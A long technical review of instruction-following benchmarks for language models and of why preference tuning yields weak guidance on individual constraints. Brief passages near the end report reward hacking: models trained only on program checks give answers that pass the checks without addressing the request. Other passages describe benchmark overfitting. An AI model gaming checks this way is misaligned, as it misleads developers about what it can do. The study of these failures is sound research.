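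When the models checked and revised their own answers in a second pass, the share of answers that met every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus.

Generating five answers and counting a success if any passed helped more. If attempts were independent, a 30% success rate would rise to 83% with five tries. The largest gains were between 22 and 24 points, less than half of what independent attempts would have given. The five answers were almost always different, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Five tries therefore allowed only one or two more constraints before the success rate fell below half.

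The token limit mattered more than planning for some models. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell below half at five constraints instead of three. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Part of the decline in CSE therefore reflects models running out of tokens, which is more likely when there are more constraints to reason about.

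### Constraints spread through a conversation

*ComplexIF* introduces constraints as a conversation develops. A language model plays a user who works on a task over four to ten turns. Each conversation contains one to three format constraints from IFBench's test set, the first in the opening message and any others later. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the assistant's earlier replies, then made up to eight attempts at the final reply. The team kept a conversation only if at least one attempt satisfied every constraint. The tested model sees the whole conversation and writes only the final reply, which must meet all the user's requests so far.

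The team tested 14 models on 1,245 of these conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, satisfying every constraint in 48.4% of them, while the models averaged 25.1%. The next table gives average rates in per cent.

| Constraints | All-constraints rate | Per-constraint rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| Two | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Three | 12.5 | 37.6 |

Each time a constraint was added, every model became less likely to satisfy all of them. With three constraints, most models succeeded about a third as often as with one, whether their single-constraint rate was 16% or 41%. Only the two Gemini models still succeeded about half as often.

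The constraints are hard even on their own. One requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order, and only the Gemini models ever wrote one. In another conversation, the last word of each sentence in a poem had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 broke this rule by ending one sentence with "sea" and beginning the next with "Sea-light".

Misses tended to occur together here as well. Models met all constraints about 3 percentage points more often with two constraints, and 6 points more often with three, than they would have if misses were independent. The team attributes this to tasks that are hard as a whole. In its analysis, 36% of the tasks were solved by no model, and 4% were solved by every model.

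### Semantic constraints

A second part of *ComplexIF* tests mainly semantic constraints, such as keeping to a persona or writing for a particular audience. Its 1,471 tasks have an average of 6.8 rubric items each. An LLM judge checks most of the items and programs check the rest. Models satisfied 90.6% of the items, but even the best, Claude Opus 4.6, satisfied every item on only 76.5% of tasks. The average share of tasks with every item satisfied fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three items to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20.

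The largest group had only 24 tasks, but its success rate was still far higher than the 9% or so that the models' per-item rates would give if misses were independent. Semantic misses probably cluster because one mistake, such as misunderstanding the audience, can break several items at once.

The format constraints came from a test designed to be difficult, whereas the rubric items describe ordinary requests. The gap between 90.6% for rubric items and 37.5% for format constraints therefore does not show that semantic constraints are easier in general. In one of the ordinary requests, a system prompt told the model that its knowledge of social media trends ended in early 2023 and that it should acknowledge this limit if asked about later trends. Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave confident advice on what was popular in June 2024.

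The scores also depend on the judge. Three judges scored the same answers, and the average share judged to meet every constraint was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The judges ranked the 14 models almost identically, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often any one of them succeeds.

### A flat rate in one test and a falling rate in another

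In CSE and ManyIFEval, the per-constraint success rate falls as constraints accumulate, but in the format tasks of *ComplexIF* it stays between 33% and 40%. The paper concludes that adding constraints does not make each one harder to satisfy. That may be true for two or three constraints, but the other tests suggest that it stops being true as more are added.

Three constraints may be too few to show much decline. On ManyIFEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's per-constraint success rate was 95% with one constraint and 96% with three. In CSE, Claude 4.7 Opus scored 78.9% with one constraint, 84.8% with three and 66.3% with eight.

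How the team selected conversations probably matters too. It discarded a conversation if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 failed all eight attempts. A very hard constraint is more likely to survive this filter alone than alongside two others, so the conversations with three constraints may contain easier constraints. The weaker models' results support this explanation. Qwen3 32B, for example, satisfied 16.4% of constraints when there was one and 26.5% when there were three. Adding constraints is unlikely to have made each one easier to satisfy, so the mix of constraints probably changed.

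CSE has the opposite bias for models that reason at length, because some ran out of tokens. Running out of tokens cannot explain the decline on ManyIFEval for models such as GPT-4o, which do not reason before answering.

### What reasoning adds

Reasoning before answering helps when there are several constraints. On ManyIFEval, o3-mini satisfied all ten constraints 53% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64% at medium and 78% at high. DeepSeek-R1's recorded reasoning goes through the constraints one by one and suggests words that would satisfy them.

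*ComplexIF* compares the same models with different amounts of reasoning on its format tasks.

| Model | Reasoning setting | All-constraints rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | off → on | 16.0 → 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | off → on | 22.3 → 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | low → medium → high | 12.7 → 16.5 → 23.1 |

Increasing the Qwen models' size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters added about seven points. Turning reasoning on added more, but it also made their responses seven to nine times longer. In the main results, which averaged 25.1%, reasoning was on for the proprietary models and off for most of the others. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than the 31.5% Claude Opus 4.6 scored in the main results.

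These gains are compatible with the failure of planning in CSE, because a long stretch of reasoning lets the model write a draft, check it and change it, whereas a plan alone doesn't let it count words or catch a repeated phrase. DeepSeek V4 Pro's improvement from a second pass fits this explanation. Models that reason still make errors of execution. On one CSE prompt, Claude 4.7 Opus had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted, counted and revised, but two of the three pairs still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order.

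### Fifty turns

*ComplexIF* found no effect of conversation length between four and ten turns, and models satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as recent ones. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde et al.) found a different result in much longer conversations. It tested 11 models on conversations of 50 turns, with a new question at each turn and constraints taken from real chats.

Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the first message contained one constraint, and by 38% when it contained three. It fell by 63% when the user introduced the three constraints gradually, but that figure exaggerates the effect of time because the first answer had to satisfy only one constraint and the last had to satisfy three. It is fairer to compare conversations from the turn when the third constraint arrived, since all three then applied in both cases. From that turn on, models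 did worse if the constraints had come one at a time than if they had come together at the start.

Replacing an old constraint with a new one restored accuracy to about its initial level, so the models could still follow a new instruction late in a conversation. Accuracy then declined faster than before. Limited memory for earlier text cannot fully explain the decline, because accuracy still fell by 27% in a version of the test where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

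The two tests also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote them, so the tested model may see several examples of the constraints being followed. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own answers, so once it ignores a constraint, the conversation contains an example of ignoring it. Neither team tested whether this explains the difference in results.

SEQUOR tested mostly open models, and the best performer was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model. Its accuracy fell by up to 12% with a single constraint, 25% with three given from the start and 40% with three added gradually. Some of the 40% drop could come from the judge, GPT-OSS 120B, which sometimes marks compliant answers as failures. If its errors are independent, it would pass a perfect answer 88% of the time with one constraint and 69% with three.

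## Whether a high test score shows the skill

A model can score highly on a test of constraints because it follows instructions well in general, or because its developers trained it on the types of constraint in the test. Models do much worse on unseen constraints than on familiar ones. Most scores are also averages over single attempts, so they do not show whether a model would succeed every time. Scores fall when models have to pass several similar prompts in a row.

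### IFEval and its ceiling

IFEval is the most widely used test of format constraints. Its 25 constraint types include a minimum number of sentences, a required keyword, a ban on commas, an all-lowercase answer, and JSON output. Zhou and colleagues built it by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to each simple request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited the prompts by hand.

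In November 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts on the strict check and 79.3% on the loose one, which ignores bold marks and an opening or closing line. Google's PaLM 2 Small did so in 43.1% and 47.0%, respectively.

In *Eureka* (2024), a Microsoft comparison of nine language models, the strongest model in each family passed 80% to 82% of prompts. Scores on some groups of constraints, such as the language of the answer, were already close to 100%. By the end of 2025, overall scores had little room left to rise. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 passed 95.9%, or all but about 22 of the 541 prompts, and four other proprietary models passed more than 93%.

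Some of this progress came from training on the types of constraint that IFEval tests. Pyatkin and colleagues point out that developers commonly generate training data for this skill. Nvidia, for example, reports combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list to train Nemotron-4 340B.

### New constraints on real prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test constraints that models had not been trained on. They wrote 58 new types of constraint, some based on the skills they thought a model needs and others suggested by users of language models. They added most of them to requests from the unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Human reviewers checked that each constraint suited its request.

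Some of the 58 types are ordinary, such as writing dates in a set format or filling in a template. Others are puzzles, such as using only words whose length is a prime number or including at least ten palindromes of five or more letters.

When IFBench came out in 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on it. The number of constraints cannot explain why they scored lower than on IFEval, because IFBench has at most two per prompt and IFEval has up to three.

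### Overfitting or harder constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval, learning its 25 types of constraint rather than a general ability to follow constraints. They argue that the two tests work the same way and differ mainly in their constraints.

But the new constraints were also chosen to be challenging. A model trained on neither constraint would presumably avoid commas more reliably than it would use only words of prime length. Scores within IFBench suggest that difficulty matters a great deal. The DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 met 45.3% of the counting constraints and 35.2% of the format constraints, but only 7.0% of the constraints on individual words. All of these types were new, although the counting constraints resemble IFEval's more closely than the others do.

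Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would test models on new constraints that are no harder than IFEval's, such as a ban on semicolons instead of a ban on commas. A model with the general skill should do about as well on these as on IFEval. The second would train a model without any of IFEval's constraint types and score it on both tests, so that familiarity could not explain a gap. The paper includes neither, but it does include experiments that keep the test the same and change only the training, so any difference in score must come from the training.

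In these experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues started from the DPO-trained Tülu 3 and used reinforcement learning with rewards from programs that checked the constraints. In one experiment, they varied the numbers in the constraints, for example by training a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing it on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on different numbers from the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same numbers, so practice with some sentence limits doesn't fully carry over to others. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

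A second experiment left out one category of constraint from training at a time. IFEval scores fell most without the length or keyword constraints, and hardly changed without those on letter case or on formats such as bullet points. The starting model already met 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of those on letter case, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length. Scores therefore fell most when the missing category was one where the model had more left to learn, which suggests that training on other categories was a poor substitute. The small losses for format and letter case are weak evidence of generalisation, because Tülu 3 had already been trained on synthetic data for following constraints.

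The team also trained models on 29 new types that are not in IFBench, plus between five and 25 of IFEval's types. Training on the full combination gave the best IFEval score, while the number of IFEval types made less difference to the IFBench score. One would expect this if training mostly improves performance on the types a model is trained on.

Overfitting therefore does occur, but these experiments cannot show how much of the gap between the two tests it causes. A large part of the gap could come from the difference in difficulty.

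The boundary between seen and unseen constraints is also less clear, because a developer who uses the published training set trains the model on some of what IFBench tests. One of the 29 training types requires a keyword to be a particular word of a particular sentence, and one of IFBench's 58 types requires the same thing. Another training type requires a palindrome, and the test requires ten.

### IFBench scores in 2026

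Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, runs IFBench on new releases. In late November 2026, its *IFBench Benchmark* page listed the three highest scores in the table below. The other scores come from a May article by Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench.

| Model | IFBench score (%) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (medium reasoning) | 83.3 | November |
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9 | November |
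| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9 | November |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | May |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 | May |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3 to 58.6 | May |

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 294 questions five times, and its score is the average over all attempts. A score of 80% could mean that a model always passes the same 80% of questions, or that it passes every question four times out of five.

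The ranking does not follow general ability. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same score on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but Gemini was about 20 points ahead on IFBench. This gap suggests that difficulty alone does not explain low scores. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that scores cluster by model family. He suggested that most labs concentrate on coding and tool use, which do little to improve instruction following.

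The ranking also does not hold on every other test of format constraints. In Vasileva's test, Claude 4.7 Opus did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro with four or more constraints, partly because Gemini left out answer markers.

Ai2's article said IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index "due to saturation", explaining that it no longer separated the leading models well enough. A test can stop being useful for ranking models well before any model gets a perfect score.

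The rise on IFBench from below 50% to 83% is ambiguous in the same way as the rise on IFEval. Newer models may be better at following constraints in general, and many of them reason before answering, which helps. But IFBench's constraints and checking programs have been public since 2025, so developers can train on them too.

### Small changes to a familiar prompt

Dong and colleagues tested whether models that pass an IFEval prompt also pass very similar prompts. In a pilot, they took 48 prompts with a word limit and changed only the limit, from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B was surprisingly sensitive to the number, and changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of its answers fail.

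For the full test, IFEval++, they used a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts. Suppose the original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. The variants were of three kinds:

- Three had different wording but the same request.
- Three had an extra constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which did not count towards the score.
- Three had a changed constraint, such as "around 450 words", or a different task with the same constraint.

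A second program, also using a language model, screened out faulty variants. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts in which the team had planted errors.

A model succeeded on a case only if it passed the original and all nine variants. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%, but it was still the best of the 46 models. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model, fell from 92.1% to 71.0%. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, which went from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rankings also changed, with Gemma 3 27B moving from 17th among the open models on IFEval to seventh on IFEval++.

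Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all ten prompts, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear that models had memorised IFEval. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better because its failures clustered in the same cases.

Comparing results on each original prompt and a reworded version is more informative. GPT-5 passed both in 93.3% of cases, and it failed the reworded version in fewer than 3% of the cases where it had passed the original. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, that failure rate was about 18%. GPT-5 therefore does not seem to depend much on IFEval's exact wording, while Qwen3-0.6B is much more sensitive to it. Neither result rules out overfitting to the types of constraint, because the reworded prompts mostly keep the same types.

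Rewording did the least harm for most models. When GPT-5 had to pass the original and three variants, it succeeded 90.4% of the time with rewording, 88.7% with changed constraints or tasks and 86.5% with an extra constraint. The extra constraint was compatible with the others and wasn't scored, but it still made them harder to satisfy.

Developers could also train models specifically for IFEval++. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on other variants of IFEval's prompts, excluding exact copies of test prompts, and its IFEval++ score rose steadily to more than 45%. Training on general instructions lowered the score slightly.

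Many failures also disappeared when a model could try again. Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B when it had three attempts at each prompt and only one had to pass. A real product could gain as much only if a program could identify which answer passed.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people find easy. The test, which Google published on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts in families of four. For example, a model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them.

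The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and at least one of four attempts succeeded in every family. But when all four attempts across a family had to succeed, the models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this gap again follows from arithmetic, since four independent attempts with a 97% chance each would all succeed about 89% of the time, but the failures still matter to a business that sends the same kind of request thousands of times a day.

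The 85.8% does not estimate how consistently models follow constraints. The test covers easy questions in general, and only 52 of its prompts concern constraints, mostly bans and format rules that go against a model's usual way of answering. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The test also makes models look less reliable than a random sample of easy questions would, because Kelly and colleagues started each family of questions from one that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four attempts.

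### Which constraints are easy and which are hard

An overall score can hide large differences between types of constraint. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on business writing such as marketing emails and internal memos. Each prompt had one to 20 constraints from a list of 21. The table shows how often four of the models satisfied some of the constraints, in per cent.

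| Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contradictions | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Sentences of at most 25 words | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Avoid given keywords | 81 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| No unsupported superlatives | 69 | 71 | 75 | 66 |
| Reading-ease score of 70 to 80 | 81 | 54 | 60 | 42 |
| Body organised into lists with dashes | 99 | 42 | 66 | 7 |

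All seven models also almost always wrote with a clear purpose and in positive language. They had more trouble with the reading-ease score, which is calculated from word and sentence length, and with avoiding superlatives such as "best" unless they could cite a source. The models differed most on the dash lists. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash have opposite strengths on lists and forbidden words, so someone choosing between them would need to know which of these the job involves.

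Some constraints also made others harder to meet. Nearly all the models were more likely to miss the reading-ease target when they had to use given keywords, probably because the keywords were often long.

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. A marketing email is normally positive, clear and free of contradictions, so a model could satisfy these constraints even if the prompt left them out. Purpura and colleagues do not report how often answers met a constraint that was absent from the prompt, so it is unclear how much the instruction contributed. The scoring was also lenient, because half marks or more counted as a pass. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer from 1 to 10 on the semantic constraints, and programs gave partial marks on most of the others.

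### Are checkable constraints too artificial?

Some tests include constraints that few people want answers to meet, such as using only words with a prime number of letters. Purpura and colleagues object that many constraints in existing tests are easy to measure but have little to do with real applications. They cite IFEval's requirement for a certain number of words in capitals. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their own constraints may sometimes seem contrived.

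Ai2 replies that each constraint may look arbitrary, but users often ask for several things at once, and missing one can ruin the answer. It adds that IFBench's requests come from real conversations. This defends the requests better than it defends the constraints. IFBench also has at most two constraints per prompt, so it hardly tests whether a model can handle several at once.

A stronger defence is that answers seldom satisfy odd constraints by accident. An email may have a positive tone because emails usually do, but an email with ten palindromes almost certainly has them because the prompt asked for them. Checking answers with programs also avoids the disagreements between LLM judges that affected the semantic scores in *ComplexIF*.

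Dong and colleagues argue that a model can't handle more complex instructions unless it reliably follows simple format constraints. The argument is persuasive for word limits and required phrases, which turn up in real requests, but much less so for using words whose lengths are prime numbers. A manufacturer that wants a model to write recall notices would learn more from a few hundred test prompts with dates, phone numbers and word limits than from the model's rank on IFBench.

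## Does one overall preference teach each requirement?

A common explanation for missed constraints blames preference tuning itself. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning*, argue that RLHF works well on simple instructions but falls short on those with several constraints. They think existing methods concentrate on comparing answers and neglect what a model could learn from comparing prompts. The general argument runs:

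1. A comparison gives at most one bit of information about two whole answers.
2. Labellers and reward models weigh general quality above exact compliance.
3. The chosen answers often break constraints too.
4. Preference tuning therefore gives weak guidance on each constraint.

All three premises contain some truth, but they don't support the conclusion equally well.

### Two imperfect recall notices

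Suppose a labeller compares two answers to the recall instruction and prefers the fluent one, although it misses more constraints.

| | Fluent notice (chosen) | Dull notice (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three paragraphs | met | met |
| Under 120 words | missed (131 words) | met |
| Gives the recall date | met | met |
| Does not apologise | missed | met |
| Ends with the phone number | met | missed |

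This label is right about the phone number but wrong about length and apologies. It gives no information about paragraphs or the date, because the notices do not differ on either. Choosing the dull notice would have been right about length and apologies but wrong about the phone number. Whenever each answer meets a constraint that the other misses, either label is wrong about at least one constraint.

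In RLHF, the pair trains the reward model. A very simple reward model might add up six weights, one for fluency and one for each constraint. This pair would raise the weights for fluency and the phone number, lower the weights for the word limit and not apologising by the same amount, and leave the other two unchanged. Real reward models have no such list, but the loss still favours whatever distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. Other pairs may correct these mistakes before reinforcement learning begins.

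DPO trains the language model directly on the pair. This makes the fluent notice, including its apology and extra words, more likely relative to the dull one. Likelihood displacement may also make both notices less likely.

ORPO's SFT term also trains the model to reproduce the fluent notice, so the model would learn to apologise even if the dull notice were missing from the data.

### How much information a comparison holds

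Checking two answers against five constraints gives ten yes-or-no facts. Recording them takes up to ten bits, but a label with two possible values holds at most one. Real labels hold less because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement between labelers. If each label is an independent, noisy copy of a true preference, that rate means a label is right about 84% of the time and carries only 0.36 bits. Ranking nine recall notices can yield up to 18.5 bits, but there are 45 facts about which constraints they meet.

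The first premise is therefore true, but it doesn't prove the conclusion on its own, because a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. Suppose ending with the phone number raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 60%, other things being equal. About a hundred comparisons in which only one of the two answers has the number would be enough to detect the effect. The wrong lessons from the recall notices would also average out, as long as fluent answers were no more likely than dull ones to apologise or run long.

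That condition may not hold. Warm answers probably contain more apologies, so if labellers like warmth, a reward model can end up scoring apologies higher. Few prompts ask for a closing phone number, and fewer still combine it with a word limit, so the reward model has to generalise from other constraints. This works only if the labels depend on compliance.

### What people notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how different errors relate to an answer's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 answers from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error in the same answers. In a statistical model that predicted the ratings from the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

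In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models sound either assertive or cautious, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors when the answer was assertive. But tone had no significant effect on how often they reported formatting errors, which included breaking a length requirement.

These crowdworkers had a form that asked about formatting, but someone who only has to choose the better answer may never check it. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people read 1,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. The text was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over it to read. They went back to the prompt in only 26% of trials. They also skipped more words towards the end of an answer, where the recall notice needs its phone number, especially in answers they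 went on to reject.

The study suggests how a labeller could miss a constraint, but its pairs were ordinary conversations, and it did not measure how often people missed broken constraints. A reader can remember a short prompt without rereading it, and the blurred text made rereading slower than usual. People who agreed with each other had also read about the same share of the words as people who disagreed.

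### How well reward models detect compliance

The evidence on reward models is better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with 160 prompts, each with one added constraint of the kind used in IFBench, such as avoiding the letter "u". For each prompt, a reward model scores four answers, only one of which passes a program's check, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The team also checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the answer worse in other ways.

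The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gave the compliant answer the highest score on 66.3% of prompts. It scored 98.4% on recognising answers that stay on topic and 96.7% on safety. Fourteen of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored below 50% on constraints.

A newer test, *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), uses more complex instructions. It contains 842 of them, with an average of 5.4 constraints and about seven answers each. People or programs checked every constraint in every answer. The team counted one answer as better only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. By this rule, neither of the two recall notices above is better than the other.

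The team also removed pairs in which the less compliant answer was better in other ways, and took all the answers to an instruction from the same language model. A reward model could therefore score well without weighing good prose against compliance. A low score mostly means that the reward model failed to detect a missed constraint, however much weight it gives to quality.

The scores were very low. Kendall's correlation is 1 when a judge ranks all the answers correctly and 0 when its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. The best dedicated reward model, again Skywork's, scored 0.133, which means it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. These reward models are public, and leading laboratories may have better ones.

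Wen and colleagues also tested general language models as judges in two ways. The judge either compared whole answers or checked each answer against a list of constraints and scored it by the share it marked as satisfied.

| Judge | Comparing whole answers | Checking each constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 |
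| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.129 | 0.285 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.054 | 0.238 |

Every judge did better with the list, and the weaker ones gained most. This supports the idea that an overall judgement loses information about individual constraints. Some of the gain may come from judges not having to find the constraints themselves, since people had already corrected the lists. Even with a list, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached only 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. It was much better at recognising constraints that an answer met than constraints that the answer failed to meet.

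*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in judges that marked 653 constraints as met, partly met or missed. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time. Marking every constraint as met would have been right 85.0% of the time, because the answers fully met 555 of them. Judges often gave full credit for partial compliance. If a developer uses such a judge to label preference pairs, many of the labels will not reflect the violations the model most needs to learn from.

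The evidence therefore supports a modified version of the second premise. Reward models may well favour quality over compliance, but more fundamentally, they struggle to detect whether an answer complies. How much this harms the final model is less certain. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models in PPO training, and those with overall scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, as long as the reward model and the language model had a common origin and similar training prompts. They judged the language models by their average score on nine tests of various skills, which could hide differences in how well the models followed constraints.

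### How often the better answer is good enough

If neither answer meets every constraint, preferring the more compliant one can still reward a violation. Pyatkin and colleagues found that this was common when they tried to build preference pairs for constraint training. They wrote prompts with up to five constraints, sampled answers from five models and checked them with programs.

| Model | Answers that met every constraint |
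|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 15% |
| Yi 34B Chat | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% |

If a model meets all the constraints in 15% of its answers and its successes are independent, both answers in a pair will miss at least one constraint 72% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since the models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones. For most pairs, then, even a perfect labeller would have to choose an answer that misses a constraint.

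But the third premise depends heavily on the prompts. On the real requests that Ferraz and colleagues collected, GPT-4 satisfied every constraint 78.8% of the time. By the same calculation, both answers would miss at least one constraint in only about 4% of pairs. Imperfect chosen answers are a serious problem for hard instructions and weak models, but a small one for ordinary requests to a strong model.

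Violations in the chosen answer do more harm in ORPO, which trains the model to copy that answer, than in RLHF and DPO, where a violation in both answers partly cancels out. For example, if two recall notices both include a forbidden apology but only one ends with the required phone number, the preference label can still teach the model about the phone number.

Keeping only pairs whose chosen answer meets every constraint removes bad examples, but it also removes most of the complex instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues filtered their data this way and obtained 31,751 pairs. Of the prompts that models got completely right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five. If the final pairs had the same mix, about 17,000 would have one constraint and only about 600 would have five.

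### One score can represent several constraints

A single score can still represent compliance. A reward model could give 1 to an answer that meets every constraint and 0 to any other. Whether it learns to do so depends on its labels.

Sun and colleagues tested this by changing only the training of the reward model. They started with human-ranked answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and used programs to attach constraints to the prompts. For a 150-word answer, a program might generate "at least 100 words", which the answer meets, or "at least 200 words", which it doesn't. The reward model then has to score the same answer y higher with the prompt it satisfies, x_w, than with the prompt it breaks, x_l:

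loss = −log σ(r(x_w, y) − r(x_l, y))

As with *Suri*'s corrupted instructions, the answer is the same in both cases, so the model cannot use tone or fluency to tell them apart. Sun and colleagues also added constraints to existing preference pairs. Training widened the chosen answer's lead in reward when the new constraints favoured that answer, and narrowed the lead when they favoured the rejected one.

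Reward models trained only on the ordinary pairs picked the right answer in 64% to 69% of constraint tests, where guessing would give 50%. With the added training data, the same models scored 92% to 94%, and their accuracy on ordinary preferences rose by one to two points. The models output a single number in both cases, so that format cannot explain the original failure.

The result covers only constraints that a program can check. The researchers used programs to build both the training and test prompts, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the types of constraint. They did not test constraints such as tone or audience, for which the reward model would need labels from a person or another model.

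A constraint doesn't need a large share of the reward either. Suppose labellers value fluency at 1.0 and the absence of an apology at only 0.4. With β at 0.1, the best possible RLHF model would still raise the odds of a notice without an apology, relative to an equally fluent one with an apology, by a factor of about 55. The low weight matters when the two goals conflict, but a notice can be warm without apologising. Real training stops well short of this ideal, and the calculation assumes that the reward model reliably recognises an apology.

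Ordinary preference data often gives weak guidance on constraints because labels don't reliably depend on compliance, reward models often fail to detect it, and few sampled answers satisfy many constraints. Developers can improve all three while still training on comparisons. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, which slows learning but doesn't by itself explain why tuned models miss constraints.

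### Failures that better labels would not fix

A model may also miss a constraint because it lacks the ability to meet it. It could learn from perfect labels that it should stay within 120 words and still write 131, because it can't reliably count words as it writes. Reasoning helps with some of these failures, which would be hard to explain if the model had simply not learned to prefer responses within the limit. In Vasileva's experiments, five attempts at the same prompt tended to fail together, which suggests that some combinations of constraints were beyond the models tested.

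Training with a separate check for each constraint doesn't remove these limits. After such training, the Tülu 3 model in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments still met only 36.7% of IFBench's constraints on sentences. Rewarding only the constraints can also make answers worse, because the reward doesn't measure quality. In *LIFT* (2026), a model trained with only a program's checks gave answers with a median length of 18 words, and some satisfied the checks without addressing the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that answer quality fell on prompts where such training had turned a failed check into a pass.

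But lack of ability doesn't convincingly explain every failure. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra, by adding instructions about behaviour to tasks that a reference model could complete without them. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the agent passed every other check and broke only an instruction. Violations were most common for instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow, such as avoiding unnecessary tool calls. Many of these instructions don't require precise counting. The developers of these agents use many kinds of training, though, so the result doesn't show that preference tuning caused the violations.

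### Separating missing ability from missing signal

The published comparisons change too many things at once to settle the question. Sun and colleagues changed the labels but also added training data. Pyatkin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did better than DPO on the same prompts, but it used a different algorithm and generated new answers during training.

A cleaner experiment could first measure the starting model's ability by sampling 64 answers to each instruction and checking every constraint. A model with a 5% chance of meeting all the constraints in each answer would succeed at least once on about 96% of instructions. Researchers would also need to sample answers without the constraints in the prompt, because a notice can stay under 120 words by luck.

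They would then train three copies of the model with RLHF, using the same pairs of answers and changing only the labels:

- **Overall preference:** people choose the answer they like better.
- **Overall compliance:** one label marks the answer that meets more constraints.
- **Separate compliance:** each constraint has its own label, and the reward model learns a score for each.

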